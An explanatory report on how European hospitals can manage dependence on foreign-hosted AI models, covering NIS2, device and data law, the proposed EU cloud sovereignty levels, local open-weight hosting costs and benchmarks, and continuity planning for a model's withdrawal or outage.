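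NIS2 requires hospitals to check their direct suppliers. When a hospital buys an AI scribe or triage tool, its direct supplier is the integrator. The hospital could therefore comply by checking the integrator, for example a small firm in Munich, without asking whose model it uses, though a careful auditor would ask about the model.

NIS2 defines an incident broadly enough to include any event that compromises the availability of a service. If a government order took a sepsis model away overnight and severely disrupted care, the hospital would arguably have to send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours. But in the memorandum to its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the European Commission describes NIS2 as fully focused on technical cybersecurity. The Commission also acknowledges there that the AI Act does not cover sovereignty, by which it means protection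 from foreign access to data and foreign interruption of services.

Since January 2025, a manufacturer in the EU that expects to stop supplying a device must warn hospitals and the authorities at least six months ahead if the loss could foreseeably cause serious harm. Lawmakers had ordinary equipment in mind, but the rule also covers software. An integrator whose sepsis score runs on Claude may get 60 days' notice from Anthropic that the model will be retired. If the integrator cannot get a replacement approved in time, its warning to hospitals will have been due about four months before that notice arrived. The rule allows for exceptional circumstances, which would surely include an order like the one in June 2026. It is doubtful that a routine retirement would qualify, since the provider's documentation makes it foreseeable.

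Device law also requires manufacturers to design software so that a single fault does as little harm as possible. A lost connection is a single fault, so a triage screen that shows a reassuring green tick when no answer has arrived would be a defect in the product, whoever caused the outage. The regulation sets no minimum uptime.

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers with no more than two months' notice, after which the old provider normally has 30 days to help them move. This is useful for records and software, but not for a model like GPT, because the customer never had a copy of it.

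### Keeping data under an approved jurisdiction

Some countries have rules specific to health data in addition to the GDPR's general limits on transfers. In Germany, doctors and hospitals that treat publicly insured patients may process health data in a cloud only if the machines are in the EU or in a country whose data protection counts as adequate. The processing company must have an establishment in Germany, and the cloud service needs an attestation that it meets the federal security office's criteria. American firms can meet all of these conditions.

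France requires any company that stores patients' data on behalf of a hospital to hold a certificate, known as HDS. The latest version requires hosts to keep the data in the European Economic Area and to tell customers about any access from outside the area or exposure to foreign law. American companies can qualify, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google all hold certificates. The rules exempt some short-term handling of data, such as data entry and formatting, so a company whose model drafts a note and stores nothing might not need a certificate.

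A stricter French label, SecNumCloud, does limit foreign ownership. It became central to the long dispute over the Health Data Hub, the national research platform that France placed on Microsoft's cloud. In 2020 the health minister promised to move the platform within two years, but he missed that target. In early 2026 the government announced that it would move the platform to a host that meets the SecNumCloud requirements. No law forced Microsoft out, and no misuse of the data came to light. The case suggests that a state can take six years or more to leave a foreign cloud even when it wants to, and that was for a research platform, which did not have to keep emergency care running in the meantime.

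The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, mostly concerns how patients and researchers get access to records. It allows but doesn't oblige member states to require hospitals to store records inside the EU. The bodies that will release data for research must generally keep it in the EU or in a country with adequate data protection. None of the regulation's duties prevents an American-owned company from holding data in Frankfurt, and most of them start in 2029 or later.

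### The proposed sovereignty levels

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order to Anthropic, the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. Three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market, by the Commission's count, and European companies' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The draft would rate cloud services at four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contain the criteria, and the law firm Eubelius describes the highest level:

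| Level | Main conditions | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The host is established in the EU and keeps its equipment and customers' data there | The host itself |
| 2 | Staff are in the EU too. A foreign owner cannot interrupt or degrade the service, reach customers' data or make the host apply foreign sanctions and embargoes | An independent auditor |
| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission makes an exception. Staff are EU citizens | An independent auditor |
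| 4 | Full control over the software supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU | An independent auditor |

Each member state would have a year to assess which public services need level 2, 3 or 4, and would repeat the assessment every two years. It would have to consider the sensitivity of the data and the risks of foreign access and disruption. Health is among the sectors covered. Public bodies whose services do not need these levels would have to use at least level 1. A public body required to change hosts would have at most 12 months to do so, so hospitals could have up to two years from the law's entry into force. Private hospitals could do the same assessment voluntarily, though the Commission could later make it compulsory.

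Level 2 is the first set of criteria in any of these texts that describes what happened in June 2026. It is unclear whether a company with an American owner could honestly meet it. Anthropic obeyed its order the same evening, and an auditor who applied the criteria as written would have to fail any host whose parent company can switch it off from abroad. If auditors accept contractual promises instead, level 2 will give hospitals little more protection than they have now.

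It is also unclear how far the draft covers the model as opposed to the cloud it runs on. The criteria include software, so a European host running an American model might have to show that nobody can disable the model remotely and that there is a plan for switching to another if a foreign government restricts it. A downloaded copy of Llama could pass, but Claude through an API could not. Public buyers could ignore the levels, however, if no adequate recognised service exists or if the cost is disproportionate. Hospitals will find the first exception easy to claim as long as the strongest models are American.

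In October 2025 the European Commission introduced a similar scoring system for sovereignty in a tender for its own institutions' cloud services, and it has since published the method for other public buyers. The system is separate from the four levels and does not bind hospitals.

### The case against more rules

Device makers think they already have too many rules. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that the Medical Device Regulation is strict enough, and that a second set of duties under the AI Act adds paperwork and may delay patients' access to new technology. The industry and the European Parliament wanted a single procedure, but the member states kept both. Legal scholar Raposo's essay *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the Act overregulation and the July changes more cosmetic than real.

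Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed the single procedure. The group, which campaigns on access to medicines, warned that AI devices would have kept the "high-risk" label with no meaningful duties attached. Under the legislators' compromise, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that integrators do not have to meet the same duty twice.

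Both sides have a point, but their dispute is about how often to check the integrator. When a tool is built on a hosted model, a second audit of the integrator would reveal little about a change made to that model in San Francisco. The cost of the audit would also burden small firms most. If they left the market, hospitals would buy from Microsoft and Oracle instead, which would increase the dependence that worries European politicians.

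Change control can also interrupt service. If a certified triage tool had been running on Fable 5 in June, the device rules might have made the integrator wait for approval before switching to Opus 4.8, while nurses assessed patients without a score. A change plan that already names a tested fallback model would avoid this, and regulators could encourage such plans without adding any new duty. The wait does protect patients from an untested score, so it is probably right for triage unless someone has tested the fallback beforehand, but it is probably not worth it for a scribe whose notes a doctor corrects.

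### Which failures the rules cover

| Failure | Nearest binding rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A government or provider withdraws the model | NIS2 continuity planning, for the hospital | Nobody has to keep serving the hospital |
| Outage | Device design rules, for the integrator; NIS2, for the hospital | Any minimum uptime for the model |
| Retirement | Device change rules and six months' notice of lost supply, for the integrator | Any minimum notice from the provider |
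| Silent update | Supplier agreements under ISO 13485, for the integrator | Any clear duty on the provider to announce the change |
| Foreign legal access | GDPR and national hosting rules, for the hospital and its suppliers | Foreign courts, which these rules do not bind |

The rules cover model retirement best, because it comes with a date that people can plan for. Silent updates are the widest gap, because an integrator can be legally responsible for a change it did not make and could not see, while the company that made the change owes the hospital nothing under device law. The written agreements required by the AI Act could narrow this gap if integrators obtained a right to notice of changes to filters and serving software, or if the EU's AI Office included such a clause in the voluntary model terms that the Act allows it to draft. The duty to have these agreements is tied to the high-risk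 rules, so it will not apply to most clinical tools until August 2028.

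## Running models locally or on domestic infrastructure

No health regulator can make a foreign provider keep a model running or announce every change to it. Some hospitals therefore run open-weight models themselves or through a company in their own country. This avoids several of the failures described so far, but it costs more, leaves the hospital with work the provider used to do, and can mean accepting a weaker model.

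### Four arrangements

The hypothetical hospital reaches its sepsis model through a foreign company's API. It could use the same model in a foreign cloud company's data centre in its own country, such as Microsoft's near Frankfurt. It could also install an open-weight model, either on machines rented from a domestic cloud company or on machines it buys.

| Failure | Foreign API | Foreign model in a domestic region of a foreign cloud | Open-weight model on a domestic cloud | Open-weight model on hospital machines |
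|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces: the host can still close the account | Removes |
| Outage | Leaves | Reduces slightly: no undersea cables | Reduces slightly: no undersea cables | Removes internet faults but adds the hospital's own |
| Retirement | Leaves | Leaves | Removes, if the hospital controls the copy | Removes |
| Unannounced change | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces: the host still runs the machines | Removes, except for the hospital's own mistakes |
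| Foreign legal access | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces: some domestic hosts do business abroad | Removes, as far as suppliers are concerned |

Moving a foreign model to a domestic region helps least. It can satisfy national hosting rules, but it does not protect the hospital from an order like the one in June 2026 or from American warrants.

An open-weight model on a domestic cloud protects the hospital only if the hospital controls its copy of the model. Many hosts sell access to open-weight models through a shared API, where the host chooses the version and numerical precision, decides when to retire the model, and can redirect requests to another model, as Together AI did. If the hospital rents a whole machine and installs the weights itself, the host's service can still fail, but the host has no reason to change the model.

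A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can keep the weights, the prompt and the surrounding software exactly as it tested them. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* lists this reproducibility as a strength of open models that run on site. Because no supplier holds the clinical notes, a foreign prosecutor who wants them has to go to the hospital or its country's authorities.

### Open-weight and closed models on clinical tasks

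Open-weight models do about as well as closed ones at extracting facts from clinical text. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) gave 46 models 380 notes from two American institutions and asked which of 29 conditions each patient had. Llama 3.3 scored slightly higher than the best GPT and Claude models, though within the margin of error. It found 76% of the conditions that were present, compared with 64% for GPT-4o, but produced more false positives. These models all date from 2024 or earlier.

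The size of the model made more difference than whether its weights were open. Llama 3.1 scored 63% with 8 billion weights and 71% with 70 billion. This is a problem for hospitals with limited hardware. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* describes a Swiss hospital where privacy concerns discourage the use of commercial models and weak hardware makes large local models hard to run.

*Who labels best?* also found that open and closed models performed equally well on CT reports about blood clots in the lungs, although the open models took 8.1 hours and the closed ones 5.2. The fastest method, which used simple written rules for most of the work and a language model only where the rules failed, took one hour and was 99.8% accurate.

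*Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters* (Warmer, Arzideh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models grade complications after liver surgery at University Hospital Essen. The open-weight models graded all 650 discharge letters on local machines. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro graded only 50, from which the team had removed names, dates and places. Those 50 included a much larger share of severe cases, so the two groups' similar scores are weak evidence that they perform equally well.

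Closed models did better in four other tests:

- Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, asked models to spot negations in radiology reports from Taiwan, such as "no evidence of dissection" (a tear in an artery wall).
- Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, put 63 questions about HIV care to ten models and had GPT-4o grade the answers.
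- Lanter, Masel and colleagues (2026), in *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, wrote 20 questions that patients might ask after orthopaedic surgery. Four surgeons in Zurich rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.
- *Influence of structured output constraints on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro* tested whether models could choose the right scan for a patient, including the body region, the use of contrast dye and the urgency.

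Several of these studies use the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a model detects with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Measure | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in notes (Mukherjee and colleagues) | F1 | 0.722 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.725 (Llama 3.3) |
| Lung clot reports (*Who labels best?*) | F1 | 0.98 (GPT-4 variants) | 0.98 |
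| Surgical complications (Warmer and colleagues) | Accuracy | 78%, on 50 letters | 78%, on 650 letters |
| Negations (Weng and colleagues) | F1 | 0.974 (GPT-5.3 Chat) | 0.957 (Gemma 4) |
| HIV care (Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues) | Reasoning, out of 5 | 4.03 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 3.87 (MedGemma) |
| Advice after surgery (Lanter and colleagues) | Overall, out of 1 | 0.949 (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | 0.873 (GPT-OSS) |
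| Choice of scan (*Influence of structured output constraints*) | Everything correct | 76% (GPT-5-Thinking) | 41% (GPT-OSS and Qwen3) |

### Which gaps matter to patients

The gap on negations is fairly harmless. An F1 score of 0.974 means about 5 errors for every 100 correct detections, and 0.957 means about 9. An error can trigger an alert about a condition the radiologist ruled out. The doctor can read the sentence and dismiss the alert, but doctors learn to ignore alerts when too many are false. Weng and colleagues also tuned their prompt on GPT-5.3 Chat, which may have favoured that model.

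Small, older-style language models beat both, scoring up to 0.985 after training on 4,200 hand-labelled reports. Weng and colleagues trained such models on a rented machine with one consumer graphics card, for 63 US cents an hour. A hospital may not need a large model, foreign or local, for a narrow task like this.

The gap in choosing scans matters more. With the open models, a radiologist would have to correct 59 of every 100 choices instead of 24, which leaves little reason to use the tool. The gap was smaller on individual items, with 88% against 95% for contrast dye, but one wrong item makes the whole choice wrong.

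In the Zurich test, the choice of open model mattered more than the choice between open and closed models. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, trailed Claude by 0.076. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, trailed GPT-OSS by a further 0.180. The surgeons marked harmful content in 9 of Apertus's 20 answers and invented content in 11, but rarely marked either in GPT-OSS's answers. Lanter and colleagues suspect that training Apertus on orthopaedic texts would close much of the gap, but they did not test this.

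MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter medical model from Google, performed nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro in an HIV evaluation and beat open models with 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored safety about 1.2 points higher than four clinicians did, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

None of these tests covers sepsis triage, so the hypothetical hospital would have to run both models on its stored cases. Before testing, it can work out how large a gap between them it should accept. With 150 patients a day, 5% of them septic, it sees about 2,740 septic patients a year. A local model that catches 5 percentage points fewer would miss about 137 more every year. A 19-day suspension like the one in June would leave about 142 septic patients without a score, and nurses would still catch some of them by hand.

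A 5-point gap would therefore do at least as much harm as a June-style suspension every year. A half-point gap would mean about 14 more missed patients a year, roughly the number of septic patients who would arrive during 44 hours of downtime. A hospital should give up a better model for the sake of control only if the local one is nearly as good.

### The system in Magdeburg

The university hospital in Magdeburg launched its local system on 3 March 2025. It is a general assistant for staff rather than a triage tool. It runs a 90-billion-parameter version of Llama on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

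Two months later, Grünig and colleagues surveyed the 322 registered users and got 91 complete responses. Of these respondents, 70.3% were extremely or moderately satisfied with the system's speed and reliability, and about 60% with the quality of its answers. About 44% said it saved them at least half an hour a week. Respondents were probably more enthusiastic than the other users, and the time savings were their own estimates. The 322 users were about a fifth of the 1,484 employees the hospital had hoped to reach.

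The most common complaint was about quality. It came from 34 people, 12 of whom mentioned false answers such as invented references. Seven complained about uploading data and six about performance. Some wanted the assistant built into the hospital's record system, where it could help write doctors' letters.

The hardware may explain some of the complaints. At 16 bits each, 90 billion weights take up 180 gigabytes, but the graphics processor has only 80 gigabytes of memory. The hospital must have compressed the weights or kept part of the model in slower memory, and either can hurt performance.

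Grünig and colleagues put the cost of running a model locally at €150 per million output tokens, compared with €10 to €15 from a public cloud. They base this on the system running 12 hours a day on working days for two years. At 25.3 tokens a second, it would produce about 546 million tokens, which implies a total cost of roughly €82,000. They do not include maintenance, upgrades or security patches.

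The true cost per token could be higher, because the machine is sometimes idle, or lower, because serving software can usually process several requests at once. Grünig and colleagues expect a more efficient model to halve the cost, but they still consider local hosting much more expensive than the cloud. They think a hospital may accept the higher cost in exchange for control over its data, but suggest that rented machines in Europe might be better value.

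### Chinese hospitals and DeepSeek

China has tried local hosting on a much larger scale. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and by early March at least 300 Chinese hospitals were using the company's models, according to the South China Morning Post. The Wire China cites a count of more than 755 hospitals and clinics by May.

Of the 20 top-ranked hospitals in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, 14 ran their models locally, and the other six did not disclose their arrangements. All ten regional and smaller hospitals in the sample ran theirs locally. The reasons included government policy and the difficulty of removing patients' identities from their notes before sending them elsewhere.

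The paper estimates the yearly cost at 100,000 to 300,000 yuan for a version with 32 billion weights and at least 2 million yuan (roughly 250,000 euros) for the full model with 671 billion. The estimate for the full model is probably too low, because it is based on 160 gigabytes of graphics memory and the weights take up about 336 gigabytes even at 4 bits each.

Hospitals that controlled their own model did not necessarily test it. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the public announcements of China's top 100 hospitals and found 58 DeepSeek systems in 48 of them. Hospitals meant 35 of the systems to help with diagnosis. They mentioned a test before launch for only 21, published results for 13 and named risks for 5. No hospital explained how it had tested, and hospitals did not name the DeepSeek version for 32 systems.

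Some of the hospitals may have tested thoroughly without announcing it. But medical researchers, including Wong Tien Yin of Tsinghua University, warned in the journal *JAMA* that DeepSeek's plausible-sounding errors could create "substantial clinical risk". Running a model on a hospital's own machines protects it from foreign interference, but an untested model can still harm patients. Even so, China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* reported in October 2026 that more hospitals were developing their own language models, though the newspaper is state-owned and has little reason to dwell on problems.

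### A rough cost for one hospital

Suppose the hypothetical hospital runs its sepsis tool day and night on two servers like Magdeburg's, so that one can fail without stopping the tool. The server price is based on Magdeburg's figures, and the power draw is what Grünig and colleagues measured under load. The other prices are assumptions for a western European hospital.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
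|---|---|---|
| Two servers | €80,000 each, replaced after four years | €40,000 |
| Electricity | 1.475 kilowatts each, all year, at €0.25 per kilowatt-hour | €6,500 |
| One engineer | Salary and employer's costs | €90,000 |
| Nights and weekends | On-call pay for existing IT staff | €30,000 |
| Repairs and security tests | Outside contracts | €10,000 |
| Total | | €176,500 |

With 54,750 patients a year, that is about €3.20 per patient. At Penda's four US cents per patient, the foreign API would cost about €2,000 a year.

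This comparison slightly overstates the extra cost of local hosting, because a hospital that uses an API also needs someone to replay stored cases and test replacement models. Even if half of the engineer's work is needed either way, local hosting still costs about €130,000 a year more.

Staff account for two thirds of the total cost, so halving the price of servers would save the hospital only 11%. Renting would not save much either. Two rented machines, at an assumed €3 an hour each, would cost about €52,600 a year, slightly more than buying and powering the servers, although the host would do the repairs.

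Sharing the system saves far more. If ten hospitals of this size split the bill, each would pay about €17,700 a year, or 32 cents per patient. Together they would send 1,500 queries a day, which would keep one server busy for less than two hours if each answer were 100 tokens long. But if the shared system failed, all ten hospitals would lose their scores at once, as customers of the big clouds do in an outage.

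A hospital could also spread the cost over more tasks, such as drafting letters and notes. An annual cost of €176,500 is hard to justify for one triage score, but easier if the same machines also serve a few hundred doctors.

### The work that moves to the hospital

When a hospital runs a model locally, its own engineer, rather than a hosting provider, has to follow security announcements for the software that runs the model and install the fixes, sometimes within hours. A fix can slightly change the model's answers, so the hospital should replay its stored cases after every patch.

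If ransomware shuts down a hospital's network, a sepsis model running locally goes down too. A foreign provider's API would be little use during the outage either, because the record system that sends the queries would also be down. But the hospital would have to rebuild the local model afterwards, while the provider's model would be unaffected.

The hospital also loses the provider's safety filters. A foreign company can no longer block questions about cancer because they look like questions about biological weapons. But someone at the hospital has to check for harmful answers, and the results for Apertus suggest that this would be a lot of work with some models. If the hospital builds the triage tool itself, it also takes on the duties of a device manufacturer.

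One engineer cannot do all of this and be on call every night. A large university hospital like Magdeburg's has a data centre team, but a district hospital with five IT staff may not. For a small hospital, having a domestic company install and maintain the model on rented machines is probably safer than running a server that only one employee understands.

### Sovereign AI offerings

Technology companies sell "sovereign" clouds, data centres and models to governments that want independence, and hospitals may end up using them. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that these products often shift a country's dependence rather than end it.

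The American cloud companies' offerings differ in how much control passes to the customer. In the weakest form, the American company runs the cloud and adds controls such as customer-held encryption keys. In the next, a local company runs it. For example, the French company S3NS, controlled by the defence group Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, owned by two other French firms, uses Microsoft's. The strongest form, used mostly by defence and security agencies, is a cloud with no connection to the American company's network.

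A local operator makes it harder for a foreign court to reach patient data, but the technology is still American. Smaller companies that advertise sovereignty also depend on Nvidia's chips, chip factories in Taiwan, American cloud partners or models from foreign laboratories. Sovereign Australia AI, for instance, plans to build a model for Australia with Nvidia's chips. Moving from Nvidia to another chipmaker can mean rewriting a lot of code. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), co-author James Landay compares this kind of lock-in to the trouble of switching cable companies.

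Governments and suppliers can use these dependencies. American export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and OpenAI chose to shelve a large data centre project in Britain. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that countries should manage their dependence rather than try to end it, and recommend open-weight models as one way to reduce it.

The Stanford institute that published the brief has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and Landay is a consultant to Google. The advice to accept some dependence suits those companies. But the brief is also critical of them, and its facts about who makes the chips are not in dispute.

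The best reply is that some dependencies can harm a hospital faster than others. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the evening the order arrived. If the US government banned the sale of Nvidia chips to Germany tonight, Magdeburg's server would still work tomorrow, and the hospital would have until the hardware wore out to find another supplier. Several Chinese hospitals already run DeepSeek on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Replacing a dependency that can harm a hospital overnight with one that would take years to do so is a gain, even if the hospital is no closer to full independence.

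A developer cannot easily recall a model that has been downloaded, so its only power over the model is legal. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images, including the one used in Magdeburg, withholds rights from companies based in the EU. It is unclear whether that covers a public university hospital, and Meta does not seem to have objected. If Meta did object, the hospital might have to change models, but it would have time to contest the objection and test a replacement.

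A downloaded model can't be recalled, but it becomes outdated. It lacks information about new drugs and guidelines unless the hospital supplies it in the prompt, and closed models keep improving. To keep up, the hospital needs new open-weight models, so it depends on companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba to continue publishing them. These companies could stop, or their governments could stop them. A Swiss hospital could avoid this risk by using Apertus, the only Swiss model in the Zurich test, but Apertus came last in that test.

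## Planning for loss of the service

A hospital that relies on a foreign-run model needs a plan for working without it, as does a hospital that runs a model on its own server, because servers break down. Health services already plan for power cuts, floods and strikes, and the same method works for AI. According to NHS England's planning toolkit, the cause of a disruption is usually immaterial, because the organisation has to cope with the missing resource either way. A nurse without a sepsis score has the same problem whether the service was cut off by a broken cable or by a letter from the US Commerce Secretary. But the cause does affect how long the loss lasts, and a fallback that works for four hours may not work for a year.

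### Listing the tools and the models beneath them

The plan starts with a list of every AI tool in use. NHS England (2023) teaches planners to trace each activity down to the suppliers it depends on. For AI, this means identifying the provider and the host as well as the integrator. Each entry should give the exact model name, whether that name is a snapshot or an alias, the provider, the host, the login service, the model's retirement date and a phone number that is answered at night.

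Some AI tools will be hard to find because the hospital did not buy them as AI products. For example, a routine update can add a "summarise" button to a record system. The IT department can search its network traffic for connections to the big providers, but this misses queries that an integrator sends from its own cloud, so the hospital has to ask the integrator about those. *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, recommends requiring suppliers to disclose model changes and restrictions, and treating a refusal as a gap in the hospital's own defences.

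The list goes out of date quickly. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a guide from the US government's health IT office, suggests reviewing the list of connections between a hospital's systems every six months or every year. That interval seems about right for AI tools too, as long as someone also updates a tool's entry whenever the integrator changes its model.

### Products that fail together

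Sorting the list by model, then by provider and by host, shows which tools would fail together. George Gerchow, an adviser at IANS, warned after the June suspension that five or six of a company's software suppliers might all use the same model. He was talking about businesses in general, but hospitals buy software the same way.

Suppose the hypothetical hospital has bought a triage tool, a scribe for its emergency doctors and a tool that drafts discharge letters from three different integrators, and all three tools run on Claude. Each has a sensible downtime plan in which staff do the work by hand, but each plan assumes that the rest of the department is working normally. If all three fail together, the nurses score patients on paper while the doctors type their own notes and see fewer patients an hour. The waiting room fills up, so the nurses also have more patients to re-check. NHS England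 tells planners to allow for such compound failures and gives the failure of a large provider as an example.

The 2024 cyberattack on Synnovis, a pathology company that tests blood for several London hospitals, shows how much one shared supplier can matter, even though the service was not AI. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of 170 incidents of patient harm, including one confirmed death.

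The hospital could spread its three tools across providers. If each tool is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, at least one will be down for about 131 hours a year, but all three will almost never be down together. If they share all their infrastructure, all three will be down for the same 44 hours. Spreading them causes more outages, but smaller ones that staff can manage. It also means more contracts and more foreign companies holding patient notes. Moving the triage tool to a different provider from the rest is probably worth the trouble, but separating the scribe from the letter tool is not.

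A fallback can also fail because the main service has failed. When Claude goes down, customers that have named GPT as their fallback will send their queries to OpenAI within minutes, which could overload it. A hospital that needs its fallback to work during an outage should ask whether its integrator has reserved capacity there.

### Ranking tools by how soon patients come to harm

NHS planners rank activities by their maximum tolerable period of disruption, the time each can stop before the consequences become unacceptable. They also set a recovery time objective, a target for restoring the activity that should fall within that period. NHS England's *Business Continuity Delegate Handbook* (2023) asks for both. In Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust's *BIA Template* (2022), the most urgent class covers activities that cannot stop for more than an hour.

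These limits apply to activities. Finding septic patients belongs in the most urgent class, but the model that helps to find them may not, because nurses can screen for sepsis without it. For triage, the hospital therefore needs a short limit for having no screening at all and a longer one for screening by hand. The longer limit depends on how long the department can spare the nurses.

Straw and colleagues offer some evidence about which patients are at risk when digital services fail. They reviewed 59 studies of cyberattacks on health services in 13 countries, along with Reddit posts, and collected 316 reported harms to patients. Patients with strokes, cardiac arrests and major injuries were at risk because their outcomes depend on treatment within minutes or hours. Patients with cancer or diabetes, and those who rely on community prescriptions, were at risk because their care depends on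 digital systems and they can deteriorate quickly. The counts do not show how common these harms are, and a cyberattack disrupts far more of a health service than the loss of an AI tool would.

For the hypothetical hospital, a reasonable ranking might look like this. The times are judgements, and clinicians in each department should set their own.

| Activity | Effect of losing the AI tool | Longest tolerable loss | Fallback |
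|---|---|---|---|
| Triage for sepsis | Some septic patients wait too long | Ten minutes with no screening, about a week on paper | A second model, then a paper score |
| Discharge letters | Letters go out late | A few days, or less if medicines have changed | Staff write them |
| Checking diagnoses in clinic | Some errors go uncaught | A few weeks | Printed guidelines and a senior colleague |
| Note-taking | Clinics run late | A few weeks | Typing |

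### Choosing and testing a fallback

The best fallback depends on the kind of loss:

| Fallback | Provider's outage | Order against one model | Order against the whole provider | Order against all American providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | Rarely works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Another American provider's model | Works, unless the two share a host or login | Works | Works | Fails |
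| Open-weight model at home | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Paper score | Works | Works | Works | Works |

For triage, the hospital should keep a paper score, such as Britain's National Early Warning Score, whatever else it has. This score adds up points for breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. A nurse can work it out in minutes without a network.

An integrator can point its software at a different model by changing one line of configuration, but the new model may not do the same job. One reason is that the prompt's wording and examples suit the original model and can make another model too cautious or too relaxed.

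Switching to a backup model can also change the output format. In the Claude tests by Chishti and colleagues, one model wrapped its output in an extra layer of data, three returned an empty result for security reasons, and one wrote in the wrong programming language. These models all came from one company, so switching between companies probably causes more trouble. In a triage tool, software built to read "72" might receive "72 out of 100, high risk", and if it cannot read this, the patient has no score.

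The hospital also needs to set a new alert threshold for the fallback model. Suppose the original model scores patients from 0 to 100, raises an alert at 60, and catches 92% of septic patients. The fallback might rank patients almost as well but give lower scores, so that it catches only 80% at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold to 52 might restore the 92% but increase false alarms from, say, 8 a day to 13, and the hospital has to decide whether its nurses can handle the increase. It should choose the threshold on one set of stored cases and test it on another, because a threshold usually performs better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones.

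The test needs enough septic patients to rule out a serious loss of accuracy. Since both models score the same patients, only their disagreements matter. Suppose they disagree about 10% of septic patients, with half of the disagreements in each direction. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a fallback that is 5 percentage points worse, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting one, the hospital needs

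(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 247 septic patients

At 7.5 a day (5% of 150), the hospital could get them from about five weeks of its own records. A doctor should then read the notes of every patient whom the original caught and the fallback missed. If most are, for instance, elderly people without a fever, the downtime procedure can include an instruction for nurses to look out for such patients.

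The fallback model also needs upkeep, because it too can drift or be retired. Replaying the stored cases through it every night, as the hospital does with the main model, would cost about another $3,100 a year. It would also send those patients' notes to a second company, which matters if that company is foreign too.

### Writing and rehearsing the downtime procedure

ONC wrote its guide for the loss of a whole record system, but most of its advice also applies to the loss of an AI service. It recommends a written policy covering when to declare a downtime, who is in charge, how to tell everyone, and how to get information from paper back into the record. Each unit should have a paper copy of the policy. Announcements should not depend on the systems that have failed, so a chain of phone calls is better than an email.

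ONC also counts an unacceptably slow system as downtime and sets an ideal response time of under two seconds for important tasks. Language models often take longer than that, so the hospital needs its own limit. For triage, a sensible rule is to treat a score as missing if it has not arrived within two minutes.

The software can switch to the fallback model automatically when it gets errors, as long as the screen shows which model produced the score. Wrong answers from the main model cause no error if they are in the right format, so somebody must also be able to turn the tool off at any hour. In *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026), health IT leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of the American hospital group Parkview Health, explain why hospitals now design this switch before a tool launches. Designing it early also makes the team work out what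 staff will do once the tool is off.

ONC suggests keeping enough paper forms for at least eight hours. The hypothetical hospital would see about 50 emergency patients in that time, so 100 forms would cover a busy shift.

The hospital has to practise its continuity plan. ONC recommends unannounced drills at least once a year, and NHS England's *Data Security Standard 7* (2023) requires a yearly test of the plan with a report to senior management. One drill a year will not reach every nurse on every shift, so a short exercise on each shift pattern would be better.

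The plan needs separate instructions for returning to normal. A technician should replay the stored cases before nurses rely on the score again, because the service may have changed during the outage. Staff also need to enter the paper scores into the record. The hospital can then run the model on the notes of everyone it saw during the outage and phone any patient with a high score who has gone home.

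### Whether staff can manage without the tool

A paper score helps only if nurses can still recognise a sick patient without prompting. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

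The examinations were done by 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

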